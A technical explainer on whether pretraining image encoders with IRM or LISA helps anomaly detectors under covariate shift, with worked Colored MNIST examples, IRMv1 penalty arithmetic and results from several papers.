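# Pretraining encoders for invariance with IRM or LISA: what anomaly detectors gain under covariate shift and lose in-distribution

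## Anomaly detectors, encoders and covariate shift

Anomaly detection is picking out samples that differ from normal ones, such as a cracked part on a production line or tumour tissue on a microscope slide. Engineers fit an anomaly detector on normal samples only, because anomalies are rare and nobody knows in advance what they will look like. The detector then scores how abnormal each new sample is.

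Most current image detectors compute that score from features rather than pixels. An encoder, a neural network usually pretrained on another task, turns each image into a vector of numbers (its features), and the detector compares these vectors. This works well when the test images come from the same conditions as the training images, but often fails when the lighting, background or camera changes. One proposed remedy is to pretrain the encoder on images labelled by source, such as the hospital or camera they came from, and use the labels to discourage features that depend on the source. Two methods for doing this are invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which seeks features on which the same classifier is optimal for every source, and LISA, which blends pairs of training images chosen by class and source.

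Studies disagree on whether pretraining an encoder with IRM or LISA helps a detector. *Env-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Smeu, Burceanu et al., 2022) reported that it improved the detection of unfamiliar animals in wildlife camera photographs. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang et al., 2023) reported a sharp drop in performance with the same approach on altered images of handwritten digits and clothing.

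### From an image to a score

*Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen, 2020) describes a very simple detector that works on image features. It resizes each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels, crops the central 224 × 224, and passes the crop through a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, already trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The detector ignores the class that the network would predict and uses the output of the last pooling layer, just before the classification step, as the photograph's features.

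Every normal training image goes through the same steps once, and the detector stores the resulting vectors. To score a new image y with features f(y), it finds the k stored vectors f nearest to f(y) and averages their squared distances:

d(y) = (1/k) Σ ‖f − f(y)‖²

An image whose score exceeds a chosen threshold counts as an anomaly. The only free parameter is the number of neighbours, k. Bergman and colleagues found that two usually worked best, though the choice made little difference. The procedure doesn't train a network on the normal images, yet it detected anomalies accurately with as few as ten of them. They attribute this to the encoder placing images of one class in a fairly compact region, so that a normal test image has many stored images nearby and an anomaly has few.

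The formula does not distinguish important differences from trivial ones. If a change of lighting moves f(y) as far as a defect does, it raises the score by the same amount. The encoder alone determines which differences count and how heavily.

The nearest-neighbour method is one of a family of simple detectors that use frozen features, meaning that the encoder's weights don't change after pretraining. Smeu and colleagues used detectors from this family, while Carvalho and colleagues used deep detectors, which train a network on the normal samples. *PANDA* (2020), for example, adapts the pretrained features and uses nearest-neighbour scoring without adaptation as its baseline. Student–teacher detectors keep a pretrained "teacher" network frozen and train a "student" network to reproduce the teacher's features on normal images; a new image's score is the mismatch between the two. The choice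 of detector could matter for the dispute because a simple detector passes on whatever pretraining did to the features, good or bad, whereas a deep detector's further training on normal samples may undo the benefit or interfere with it.

### AUROC, and what it leaves out

Papers usually compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal sample. For example, if three normal images score 1, 2 and 4, and two anomalies score 3 and 7, there are six pairs of one anomaly and one normal image. The anomaly at 7 outscores all three normal images and the anomaly at 3 outscores two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means normal images tend to score higher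 than anomalies.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even when a detector no longer separates anomalies from normal images at its threshold. With a threshold of 4.5, the detector in the example flags one anomaly and no normal images. If new lighting adds 4 to every score, the AUROC is still 0.83, but all five images exceed the threshold. If the new lighting affects only the normal images, their scores become 5, 6 and 8 while the anomalies stay at 3 and 7, and the AUROC falls to 2/6, or 0.33.

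*ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) measured how random pixel noise affects both a fixed threshold and the AUROC on photographs of bottles from MVTec AD, a standard collection of industrial-inspection images. The detector used nearest-neighbour distances between image patches, with frozen features from the general-purpose encoder DINOv2. A threshold that gave 5% false alarms on clean normal bottles flagged every normal bottle with noise added. The AUROC fell from 1.00 on clean images to 0.74 with noise on the normal bottles only and to 0.73 with noise on all of them. On four other MVTec categories (cables, hazelnuts, metal nuts and wood), the same noise lowered the average AUROC only from 0.989 to 0.988. The harm from a shift evidently depends heavily on the object, but the AUROC alone cannot show whether a fixed threshold would still have worked on those four categories.

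### Environments, content and style

An environment, also called a domain, is a labelled subgroup of the data with its own distribution, such as the slides from one hospital or the photographs from one camera. Smeu and colleagues describe each image as generated by two hidden factors, content and style. Content determines whether the image is normal. Style is everything else that varies, such as background, illumination or the stain on a slide. Environments share content but differ in style. Carvalho and colleagues write the same idea as X = (Xₐ, Xₑ), where Xₐ determines whether the sample X is an anomaly and the environment influences only Xₑ.

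The split depends on the task. Brightness is style for someone looking for tumours and content for someone looking for faulty lamps.

*A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) uses two collections of brain scans to show how style can mislead a detector. In both collections, healthy brains are normal and tumours are anomalies, but only one collection's scans include the skull, which appears as a curve around the brain. Mirzaei and colleagues fitted RD4AD, a student–teacher detector, on healthy scans with skulls. It reached an AUROC of 0.986 on further scans with skulls but only 0.437 on scans without them, which is worse than guessing.

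The cause is the training data. A classifier learns from a contrast between classes, and if a style feature turns up in several classes, the data contain evidence that it does not matter. A detector trains on only one class, so every feature that the normal samples share, including the skull, fits equally well as a mark of normality. As a result, normal samples in a new style look abnormal, and anomalies in the familiar style can go undetected. Carvalho and colleagues give the example of a bank whose normal transactions mostly fall in business hours. A detector that relies on the hour will flag an honest customer who is active at night and miss a fraud at noon.

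More generally, they argue that anomalies are themselves samples from a shifted version of the normal distribution, so a detector has to react to one shift and ignore another. Normal samples from a single environment contain nothing that distinguishes the two shifts. Environment labels can help, because any systematic difference between the normal samples of two hospitals may be a matter of style. This is the main argument for using environment labels, but Mirzaei and colleagues object that in many real collections nobody has recorded them.

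The cleanest measurements of how much detectors lose under shift hold the content fixed. In *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023) fitted detectors on one handwritten digit from MNIST, treated the other nine digits as anomalies, and tested on MNIST-M, which superimposes random coloured patches on the same kind of digits. RD4AD fell from 0.989 to 0.581, and an older detector, Deep SVDD, fell from 0.977 to 0.499. Milder changes had smaller effects, and brightening the MVTec images lowered RD4AD's score by about 0.02. Mirzaei and colleagues tested ten existing detectors on twelve pairs of datasets with matching content and different style. Average AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83 in the original style and from 0.58 to 0.64 in the new one, and every detector lost at least 0.13 on average.

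Comparisons between different benchmarks need more care. *NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) compares results on MVTec AD with results on AeBAD-S, a set of photographs of aero-engine blades that vary in lighting, background and viewpoint. The detector PatchCore scores 0.991 on MVTec AD and 0.685 on AeBAD-S; the much newer RAD scores 0.996 and 0.748. Some of this gap probably comes from the blades being harder to inspect than the MVTec objects under any lighting, rather than from the shift. Even NFAD, a detector built to suppress such shifts, reaches only 0.906 on the part of AeBAD-S that has no shift.

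### Two meanings of covariate shift

In statistics, covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs X that leaves P(Y | X), the distribution of the label given the input, unchanged. Wang and Veitch (2022) use the term this way in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*.

Carvalho and colleagues mean a change in style features. On their definition, an encoder's output Z is invariant under covariate shift if its distribution is the same whichever style one imposes:

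p(Z | do(Xₑ = x)) = p(Z | do(Xₑ = x′)) for any two styles x and x′

The "do" marks an intervention, meaning that someone sets the style to x rather than observing samples that happen to have it. Carvalho and colleagues reserve "domain shift" for a change of environment, such as a move to a new hospital. Such a change can alter many things at once, and they expect it to be harder to handle. Smeu and colleagues use the term "Style OOD" (out-of-distribution in style), Mirzaei and colleagues use "style shift", and Cao, Zhu and Pang use "distribution shift". In the experiments on detectors, all of these terms refer to roughly the same thing.

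The statistical and style senses of covariate shift often coincide. For example, a new background behind a clearly visible bird changes the input but not the correct label. The two senses differ when style carries information about the label. Wang and Veitch discuss a network that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at eleven clinics in Thailand, where room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops all affected the pictures. In their hypothetical example, staff are more likely to leave the light on for patients with poor eyesight, so brightness predicts disease without causing it. At a clinic with other habits, the same photograph implies a different probability of disease, so P(Y | X) has changed. This shift involves style but is not a covariate shift in the statistical sense. A link between style and label that holds in the training data but need not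 hold elsewhere is called a spurious correlation.

Covariate shift can also come from a change in content. If a factory starts making more of one normal variant and fewer of another, the distribution of inputs changes but P(Y | X) does not.

### Invariant and informative

Wang and Veitch point out that an encoder with a constant output is perfectly insensitive to style but useless. They therefore look for the invariant features that best predict the label. A detector's training data contain no anomalies, so Carvalho and colleagues can't use that criterion in the same form. They instead look for invariant features that keep as much information as possible about the original sample.

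They illustrate the two requirements with points (x₁, x₂, x₃). A point is normal if x₁ = x₂ and both lie between 0 and 1. The third coordinate, x₃, is the environment and doesn't affect whether a point is normal. All training points have x₃ = 0. One encoder keeps only x₁, another keeps x₁ and x₂, and a third keeps all three. The table applies nearest-neighbour scoring to their example, using the squared distance to the closest training point.

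| Encoder keeps | Normal (1, 1, 0) | Anomaly (1, 2, 0) | Normal, new environment (1, 1, 1) | Anomaly, new environment (1, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An encoder that keeps every feature works in the training environment. In the new environment, a normal point scores as high as a real anomaly did in training, so any threshold that caught that anomaly also flags the normal point. An encoder that keeps only x₁ doesn't depend on the environment at all, but it discards the information needed to detect the anomaly, even without a shift. Only the encoder that keeps x₁ and x₂ is both invariant and informative.

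The example is simple because style has its own coordinate, which is rare in real features. It still suggests how pretraining for invariance could backfire. Suppose the pretraining task is to distinguish two classes that differ only in x₁. An encoder that drops x₂ performs just as well on that task and is perfectly invariant, but a detector that uses its output cannot find the anomaly.

A fair test of environment-aware pretraining therefore runs the same detector on two encoders, one pretrained this way and one trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method, which minimises average loss and ignores environments. The difference in AUROC should be measured both out-of-distribution, on images from environments or styles absent from training, and in-distribution, on new images from the training environments. How much in-distribution performance to trade for performance under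 shift depends on the user. A hospital network that keeps adding scanners might accept some loss on its existing ones for steadier results on the next, but a factory with one fixed camera would have little reason to.

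## Invariant risk minimisation on Colored MNIST

A classifier trained on photographs of cows and camels may learn to tell pasture from desert and then fail on a cow at the beach. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use this example to introduce IRM in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the two sets and relies on the background, because the background predicts the animal well on average. If the sets are kept separate, the link between the label "cow" and a green background differs between them, while the link between the label and the animal's shape does not. IRM uses that difference to decide which features to keep.

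### From the principle to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues divide a network into an encoder Φ and a classifier w that works on the encoder's output. Write Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) for the average loss of the two together in environment e. The IRM principle is to find an encoder on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training environment at once:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: for every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss Rᵉ than w.

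This is a two-level problem. The outer level searches for an encoder, and for each candidate the inner level finds the best classifier in each environment to check whether these classifiers coincide. Solving the problem exactly with a deep network takes too much computation.

For the usual losses, the IRM constraint requires samples with the same features to have the same average label in every environment. This is weaker in one respect than the invariance that Carvalho and colleagues require, under which the features have the same distribution whatever the style. An encoder can satisfy IRM even if the distribution of its features changes between environments. A classifier may still work well after such a change, but the change can raise a nearest-neighbour detector's scores.

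The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty. An obvious candidate is the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, but Arjovsky and colleagues show that it behaves badly. If the encoder shrinks an unstable feature almost to nothing, the best classifier compensates with an enormous weight on it, so the distance explodes just before the feature disappears. They penalise a gradient instead. They also fix the classifier, since the encoder can absorb any change to it. Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and w is just the number 1:

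minimise Σₑ ( Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ) over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

In a two-class problem, Φ(x) is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the label is 1. Multiplying by w scales every logit, and the gradient ∇_w measures how quickly the loss in environment e changes with w. A gradient of zero means that no small rescaling would reduce that loss. The penalty weight λ sets how much invariance counts relative to ordinary loss, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

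The penalty is computed only on the network's final output. Anomaly detectors usually take their features from an earlier layer, which the penalty affects only indirectly.

### The task and the results

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on an artificial task called Colored MNIST. They gave handwritten digits from 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits from 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. The digit therefore agrees with the final label 75% of the time. They coloured the images red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swapped the colour in a share of images that varied by environment. Colour agrees with the final label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

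This is a shift in style but not a covariate shift in the statistical sense, because the same image has different label probabilities in different environments. A red 7 has label 1 with probability 0.96 in the first training environment, 0.92 in the second and 0.25 at test.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and averaged the accuracy over ten runs. They included a network given only grey digits, so it could not use colour. The ideal invariant model is a hypothetical one that recognises every digit correctly and ignores colour.

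| Model | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Ideal invariant model | 75 | 75 |

ERM relies mainly on colour and does far worse than guessing once the colours reverse. IRM is less accurate in training but retains most of that accuracy at test. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) reproduced this result in *Fishr* by rerunning the code with the original settings. ERM reached 86.4% accuracy in training and 14.0% at test, while IRM reached 71.0% and 65.6%.

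### The penalty by hand

The task is simple enough to work out what IRMv1 does with it. Take a predictor that sees only colour and outputs the logit +t for red and −t for green. In an environment where colour agrees with the label with probability p, its logistic loss is

R(t) = p · ln(1 + e⁻ᵗ) + (1 − p) · ln(1 + eᵗ),

which is lowest at t = ln(p / (1 − p)). That is ln 9, about 2.20, in the first training environment and ln 4, about 1.39, in the second. No single logit is best in both. A predictor that sees only the digit needs ln 3, about 1.10, in both environments, because the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in each.

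ERM pools the environments, so if they are the same size, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time overall and the best colour logit is ln(17/3), or about 1.73. The gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is t · (σ(t) − p), where t is the logit, σ(t) is the predicted probability, here 0.85, and p is the rate at which colour agrees with the label in that environment. This is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90), or about −0.087, in the first environment and about +0.087 in the second. More confidence in colour would therefore reduce the loss in the first environment but increase it in the second. The two gradients cancel in the pooled data, which is why this logit minimises the ERM loss. IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding, which prevents them from cancelling and gives a total penalty of about 0.0150 before weighting.

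The table compares this predictor with three others. Losses and penalties are sums over the two training environments, assuming perfect digit recognition and unlimited data.

| Predictor | Loss | Penalty before weighting | Digit-only predictor scores better if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.845 | 0.0150 | 18.6 |
| Colour and digit together | 0.709 | 0.0067 | 62 |
| Digit only | 1.125 | 0 | – |
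| Constant output of 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |

The digit-only predictor's loss is 0.279 higher than the colour-only predictor's, and dividing 0.279 by 0.0150 gives the threshold weight of about 18.6. Below that weight, the colour-only predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than the digit-only one.

A predictor that adds the digit's logit to the colour's, which ERM converges to with enough data, is a stronger competitor to the digit-only predictor than colour alone. It has a lower loss and a smaller penalty than colour alone, so λ has to exceed about 62 before the digit-only predictor has the lower objective. Even then, the optimum uses a little colour. Adding a small amount of colour to the digit-only predictor lowers the loss in proportion to that amount but raises the penalty in proportion to its square, so some colour lowers the objective at any finite λ. A very large λ makes the amount negligible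 but causes other problems.

### Two kinds of in-distribution cost

On Colored MNIST, ideal invariance lowers in-distribution accuracy by ten points. The best rule for the training environments follows colour and is right 85% of the time on average, while the best rule that ignores colour is right 75% of the time. Better training cannot close this gap, because Arjovsky and colleagues designed the task so that colour predicts the label better than digit shape in training. In the test environment, ignoring colour raises accuracy from 10% to 75%. Invariance is worthwhile only if such an environment is a real possibility. The colour rule is more accurate wherever colour matches the label more than 75% of the time.

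The measured drop from ERM to IRM in training was larger, at 16.6 points (87.4% to 70.8%). It breaks down roughly as follows:

- 2.4 points are not a real loss. No rule based on digit and colour can average more than 85% on new images, so the ERM network had presumably memorised some of the flipped training labels.
- 10 points are the price of ignoring colour.
- 1.5 points are ordinary errors in reading digits, since the network trained on grey images also fell short of 75%.
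- 2.7 points are left over, and the likeliest explanation is that training with the penalty produced a worse digit reader.

The gap between IRM and the grey-digit network is larger at test, where IRM scored 6.1 points lower, though some of that comes from the colour IRM still used. The rerun by Ramé and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison on grey digits, where ERM scored 71.0% and IRM 66.1%. Colour could not help either method there, so giving it up cannot explain the five-point gap.

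Dropping a useful but unstable feature and failing to learn the stable features well affect anomaly detection differently. A detector loses nothing when its encoder drops a style feature that is unrelated to whether a sample is normal. If IRM pretraining lowers in-distribution AUROC, then either style helped to identify anomalies in the training environments, or pretraining damaged the features that describe content. Damage to the content features would also hurt detection in new environments, so the detector would lose in-distribution performance without gaining much invariance.

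### Collapse, and when to switch the penalty on

The most drastic failure is an encoder that gives the same output for every image. If that output is always zero, rescaling it changes nothing, so the penalty is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues noted this and expected the ordinary loss to rule out such solutions. The loss does rule them out in the table above, because the digit-only predictor also has zero penalty and a lower loss.

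With real data, the digit-only predictor's penalty is not quite zero. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, to solve it exactly. They then imitated sampling noise in three training environments by changing the digit's error rate from 25% to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar small changes for colour. At moderate penalty weights, IRMv1 behaved much as before. Past a certain weight, its solution jumped to a constant output of zero, the only predictor with no penalty in any sample.

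Collapse also happens in ordinary training. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, a replication of the Colored MNIST experiment on GitHub, lists it as the most common failure. When the penalty has too much weight, the network outputs one value for all images, accuracy stays at 50%, and training never recovers. With too little weight, the network behaves like ERM and gets about 10% test accuracy. A nearest-neighbour detector on fully collapsed features would give every image the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. Partial collapse would be harder to spot because the detector would still work to some extent.

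The replication succeeded because the penalty started at zero and rose slowly, so the network learned useful features before the penalty began to remove some of them. According to Ramé and colleagues, the original code uses a similar schedule, chosen by grid search, that keeps the penalty weight low until epoch 190 and then switches to a large value. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, also found that a few epochs of ERM helped a different invariance method on Colored MNIST.

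Choosing the weight and the timing is difficult because the training environments don't show which settings will work elsewhere. The replication stopped training when accuracy looked acceptable on all environments, including the test one, which is bad practice according to its own notes. The published result has a similar problem. Kamath and colleagues report that Arjovsky and colleagues set ERM's hyperparameters arbitrarily but chose IRMv1's for the best performance on a set of environments that included the test one.

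Kamath and colleagues therefore trained 100 networks of each kind with random hyperparameters, using squared error. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM on the original task, so its advantage does not depend entirely on the tuning. But when they picked the IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective, it had a notably higher test loss than always predicting zero. The 66.9% in the original table is best read as what IRMv1 can reach when the person tuning it already knows what the test environment looks like.

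### Too few environments

Colored MNIST has one unstable feature and two training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that it matters which of these numbers is larger. In the paper's model, each sample has some features whose relation to the label is fixed and others, the environmental features, whose relation to the label changes with the environment. All are normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label. If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features and the encoder is also linear, the solution to the full IRM problem ignores the environmental features when there are more training environments than environmental features, and uses them otherwise.

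For example, suppose two style features each have variance 1 and are independent given the label. In environment A, their means are 3 and 1 for the first class and −3 and −1 for the second. In environment B, the two features swap means. The best weight on either feature alone differs between A and B, so neither satisfies the IRM constraint by itself. Their sum has mean 4 or −4 and variance 2 in both environments, so its best weight is the same in both. The sum therefore satisfies the constraint and lowers the training loss, even though it contains only style information. A third environment with means 2 and 1 for the first class would break the constraint, because the sum's mean there is 3. In an environment with means 1 and −3 for that class, the sum would point to the wrong class.

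Photographs differ in many ways, including lighting, background, angle and season, and few datasets have enough labelled environments to cover them all. The theorem concerns a simplified linear model, so it doesn't give the number of cameras or hospitals a real encoder needs, but it does explain why success with two environments on Colored MNIST is weak evidence that two would be enough elsewhere.

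Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result for non-linear encoders. They construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features on almost all inputs resembling the training data and uses them as ERM would on all other inputs. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows, so in practice it is hard to distinguish from a truly invariant predictor. In a sufficiently different environment it behaves like ERM, and if the correlations reverse there, it can be wrong almost every time. They prove that such a predictor exists and scores well on IRMv1's objective, but not that ordinary training would find it.

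### What a single scaling factor cannot detect

The full IRM problem compares w with every possible classifier. IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all outputs by a common factor would lower the loss, which is a much easier test to pass. Kamath and colleagues show the difference with a version of their two-bit task in which the digit is the stronger clue. The digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, while colour disagrees 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% at test. Labels are −1 and +1, and the loss is half the squared error.

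The table gives each predictor's output for a digit that indicates +1, paired with a colour that indicates either +1 or −1. "Scaling-only IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 as its penalty weight goes to infinity.

| Predictor | Output, colour agrees with digit | Output, colour disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
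| Scaling-only IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

Full IRM ignores colour, but scaling-only IRM uses it even more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. It still meets its invariance condition because its errors balance. When colour and digit agree, the true average label is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other, so its output of 0.96 is slightly too confident. When they disagree, the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so its output of 0.29 is not confident enough. Scaling up the outputs would reduce the second error and increase the first, and in both environments the two effects cancel exactly. Kamath and colleagues show that adding any number of environments with a colour disagreement below 28% doesn't change the solution.

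IRMv1 did less badly in practice than the theory suggests. All three predictors follow the digit in their yes-or-no decisions, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these probabilities, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM, and the two had about the same test loss.

### When a network fits its training data

The penalty can also vanish without the features becoming any more invariant. Let m be the logit for a training image, with positive values favouring the correct label. That image contributes −m / (1 + eᵐ) to the gradient, which is −0.24 at m = 2, −0.03 at m = 5 and −0.0005 at m = 10. If a network classifies every training image correctly with a logit of 10, the squared gradient in each environment is about 0.0000002, so the penalty is negligible even with a weight of 100. This is true whether the network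 uses the animal or the background, or has memorised the individual images.

Colored MNIST gives some protection against this, because a quarter of the labels contradict the digit and a network can fit them all only by memorising. A large encoder pretrained on cleanly labelled photographs doesn't have this protection. If it reaches near-perfect training accuracy before the penalty is applied, the penalty may have little effect, so starting the penalty late carries a different risk from starting it early.

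Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, also warn that spare capacity in very large models may allow solutions that satisfy the penalty without the intended benefit. The arithmetic shows this can happen, but measuring how often it does would require tracking the penalty and training accuracy together while pretraining a large encoder.

### IRM in 2025 and 2026

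Researchers still use IRM as a point of comparison. Majumdar's method trains features so that a shift detector cannot detect changes across the training data. It performed about as well as IRM on a version of Colored MNIST where colour disagreed with the label 10% and 40% of the time in training. Majumdar's method needs only the order in which the data were collected, while IRM had to be given the exact boundaries between environments. When conditions change gradually, as daylight does, such boundaries may not exist.

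Grunenwald and colleagues provide the most favourable recent evidence for IRMv1. They classified book reviews, news articles and film plots after planting shortcuts in the data. In one set-up, they inserted "moon" or "sun" throughout a review, and the word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never at test. They created other shortcuts through a hidden common cause of the label and the inserted word (confounding), or by selecting which texts to include.

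Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, IRM lowered in-distribution accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points and raised accuracy under the reversed shortcut by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On the reviews with inserted words, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 75.8% in-distribution and rose from 11.7% to 67.2% out-of-distribution. The benefit grew as the two training environments diverged, and IRM reduced to ERM when they were identical.

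Two things weaken these results. Grunenwald and colleagues chose a penalty weight of 100 because it gave the best or nearly the best out-of-distribution accuracy in 31 of 48 settings, so they too tuned the method on the kind of shift it was meant to handle. The confounding results are also inconsistent, since IRM is ahead on all three datasets in the main results, but ERM has the higher out-of-distribution accuracy at every noise level in the appendix's search over penalty weights.

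They also tested less artificial shortcuts. In short biographies, gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none at test. IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%. In film reviews, they added one actor's name mostly to positive reviews and another's mostly to negative ones. The gain depended heavily on the penalty weight. At a weight of 10, IRM was slightly more accurate out-of-distribution than ERM (74.5% against 73.9%) and somewhat less sensitive to misleading names. At a weight of 100, IRM was much less sensitive to them, but its accuracy fell to 70.4%.

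The film review results show both kinds of loss. On reviews where the added name matched the sentiment, ERM scored 87.0% and IRM with a penalty weight of 100 scored 72.6%. Much of that difference came from the shortcut. On the original reviews, which had no added name, ERM still led by 75.9% to 71.6%. Those reviews lacked the planted shortcut, so the stronger penalty must have made IRM lose something else useful.

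All these experiments trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen text encoder, so IRM never changed the encoder's features. This setup allows a clean comparison with ERM and makes the failures of large networks unlikely. When the whole network was trainable, Ramé and colleagues found that IRM did worse than ERM on all five of their real-image datasets. Environment-aware pretraining for anomaly detection is closer to their setup, since the detector discards the classifier and keeps only the encoder.

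## Colored MNIST rebuilt as a covariate shift

On the original Colored MNIST, colour carries information about the label that the digit lacks, because colour tends to match the label even when the label has been flipped. Photographs labelled by people are rarely like that. Someone who labels an animal as a cow has looked at the animal, so the pasture behind it adds no information about the label once the shape is known. To study when IRM should beat ERM, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues rebuilt Colored MNIST so that its shift is a covariate shift in the statistical sense, and IRM's advantage disappeared (*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, 2020).

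### Three ways a background can go with a label

Ahuja and colleagues describe a photograph by two features, the animal's shape X₁ and the background colour X₂. The shape determines the label Y up to some noise u, in the same way in every environment. What varies is how the background relates to that noise:

- Under covariate shift, the background has no connection to u. It may still go with the label, for instance because photographers mostly find cows on pasture, but only by way of the shape.
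- Under confounding, a hidden factor influences both the background and u. Dusk, for example, might darken the background and also lead labellers to make mistakes.
- In the anti-causal case, the background is an effect of the label. An editor might read each label and paste in a matching background, even where the label is wrong.

A small anti-causal regression in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows why this matters. It sets Y = X₁ + u and X₂ = Y plus noise of variance 1, with X₁ in the role of the shape and X₂ in the role of the background. X₁ and u both have variance 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. The best prediction from both features weights X₁ and X₂ by 1/2 and 1/2 in the first environment, and by 1/3 and 2/3 in the second. ERM uses the background because it contains u. The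 best weight for the shape alone is 1 in both environments, which is why IRM can single it out.

If the background is instead X₁ plus noise, it still correlates with the label, but the best weights are 1 on X₁ and 0 on the background in both environments. ERM finds these weights without environment labels.

### How much data each method needs

Under covariate shift in general, the average label given the whole input, E[Y | X], is the same in every environment. A predictor that outputs this average has the lowest possible loss in each environment, so it also has the lowest pooled loss. ERM and IRM therefore have the same ideal solution and differ only in how many samples they need to get close to it.

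Ahuja and colleagues analyse a form of IRM that minimises the loss among predictors whose IRMv1 penalty is at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, each method comes within ν of the lowest possible loss if the number of training samples n satisfies

ERM: n > (8L²/ν²) · ln(2|H| / δ)

IRM: n > the larger of (8L²/ν²) · ln(4|H| / δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

Here |H| is the number of candidate predictors, L bounds the loss, and L′ bounds the gradient that the penalty uses. The first IRM term is the ERM requirement with a 4 in place of the 2, which adds only (8L²/ν²) · ln 2 samples. The second term, which covers the penalty, doesn't depend on |H| because only the right predictor has to pass the penalty check.

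For example, take a million candidates, L = L′ = 1, ν = ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. About 14,000 samples are then enough for ERM and about 14,600 for IRM. These numbers are similar only if ε is not too small. If ε shrinks to 0.01, the penalty term rises to about 590,000 samples and dominates. Ahuja and colleagues find no clear winner by letting the set of candidates be large while ε stays fixed. All these sample sizes come from a worst-case bound, and a real network may need far fewer.

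Confounded and anti-causal data favour IRM because the two methods no longer aim at the same predictor. ERM's requirement has the same form as before, but more data only brings it closer to a predictor that uses the background. For linear and polynomial models, IRM comes within a distance of √ε of the invariant predictor once

n > (16L′⁴/ε²) · ln(2|H| / δ)

The penalty term now depends on the number of candidate predictors, because the check has to reject every wrong predictor as well as accept the right one. IRM also needs the number of environments to grow roughly as the number of input dimensions raised to the degree of the polynomial. For inputs like images, that number is very large.

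### Linking colour and label by selection

To build the covariate-shift version, Ahuja and colleagues left the labels unchanged, so digits from 5 to 9 always have label 1 and the rest have label 0. They coloured each image at random. In the first training environment, they then kept an image with probability 0.9 if its colour matched its label and 0.1 if it did not. These probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2 in the second training environment, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the test environment.

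From 1,000 images of a 7, half in each colour, the first environment keeps about 450 in the matching colour and 50 in the other. Colour now matches the label 90% of the time, as in the original task, but the selection has only changed how common each colour is, and all 500 images still have label 1.

They also built a confounded version, in which a hidden variable determines whether the label is flipped and colour usually indicates whether it was. A network can then read the digit and reverse its answer when the colour indicates a flip, but doing so hurts its accuracy at test. A hybrid version uses the original colouring rule 80% of the time and the confounded rule otherwise.

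The table gives test accuracy in percent for ERM and then IRM, averaged over ten runs.

| Training images | Covariate shift | Original (anti-causal) | Confounded | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7 / 57.2 | 22.0 / 22.9 | 34.8 / 34.4 | 34.6 / 33.0 |
| 5,000 | 76.1 / 71.2 | 24.8 / 25.1 | 32.1 / 32.4 | 37.1 / 38.9 |
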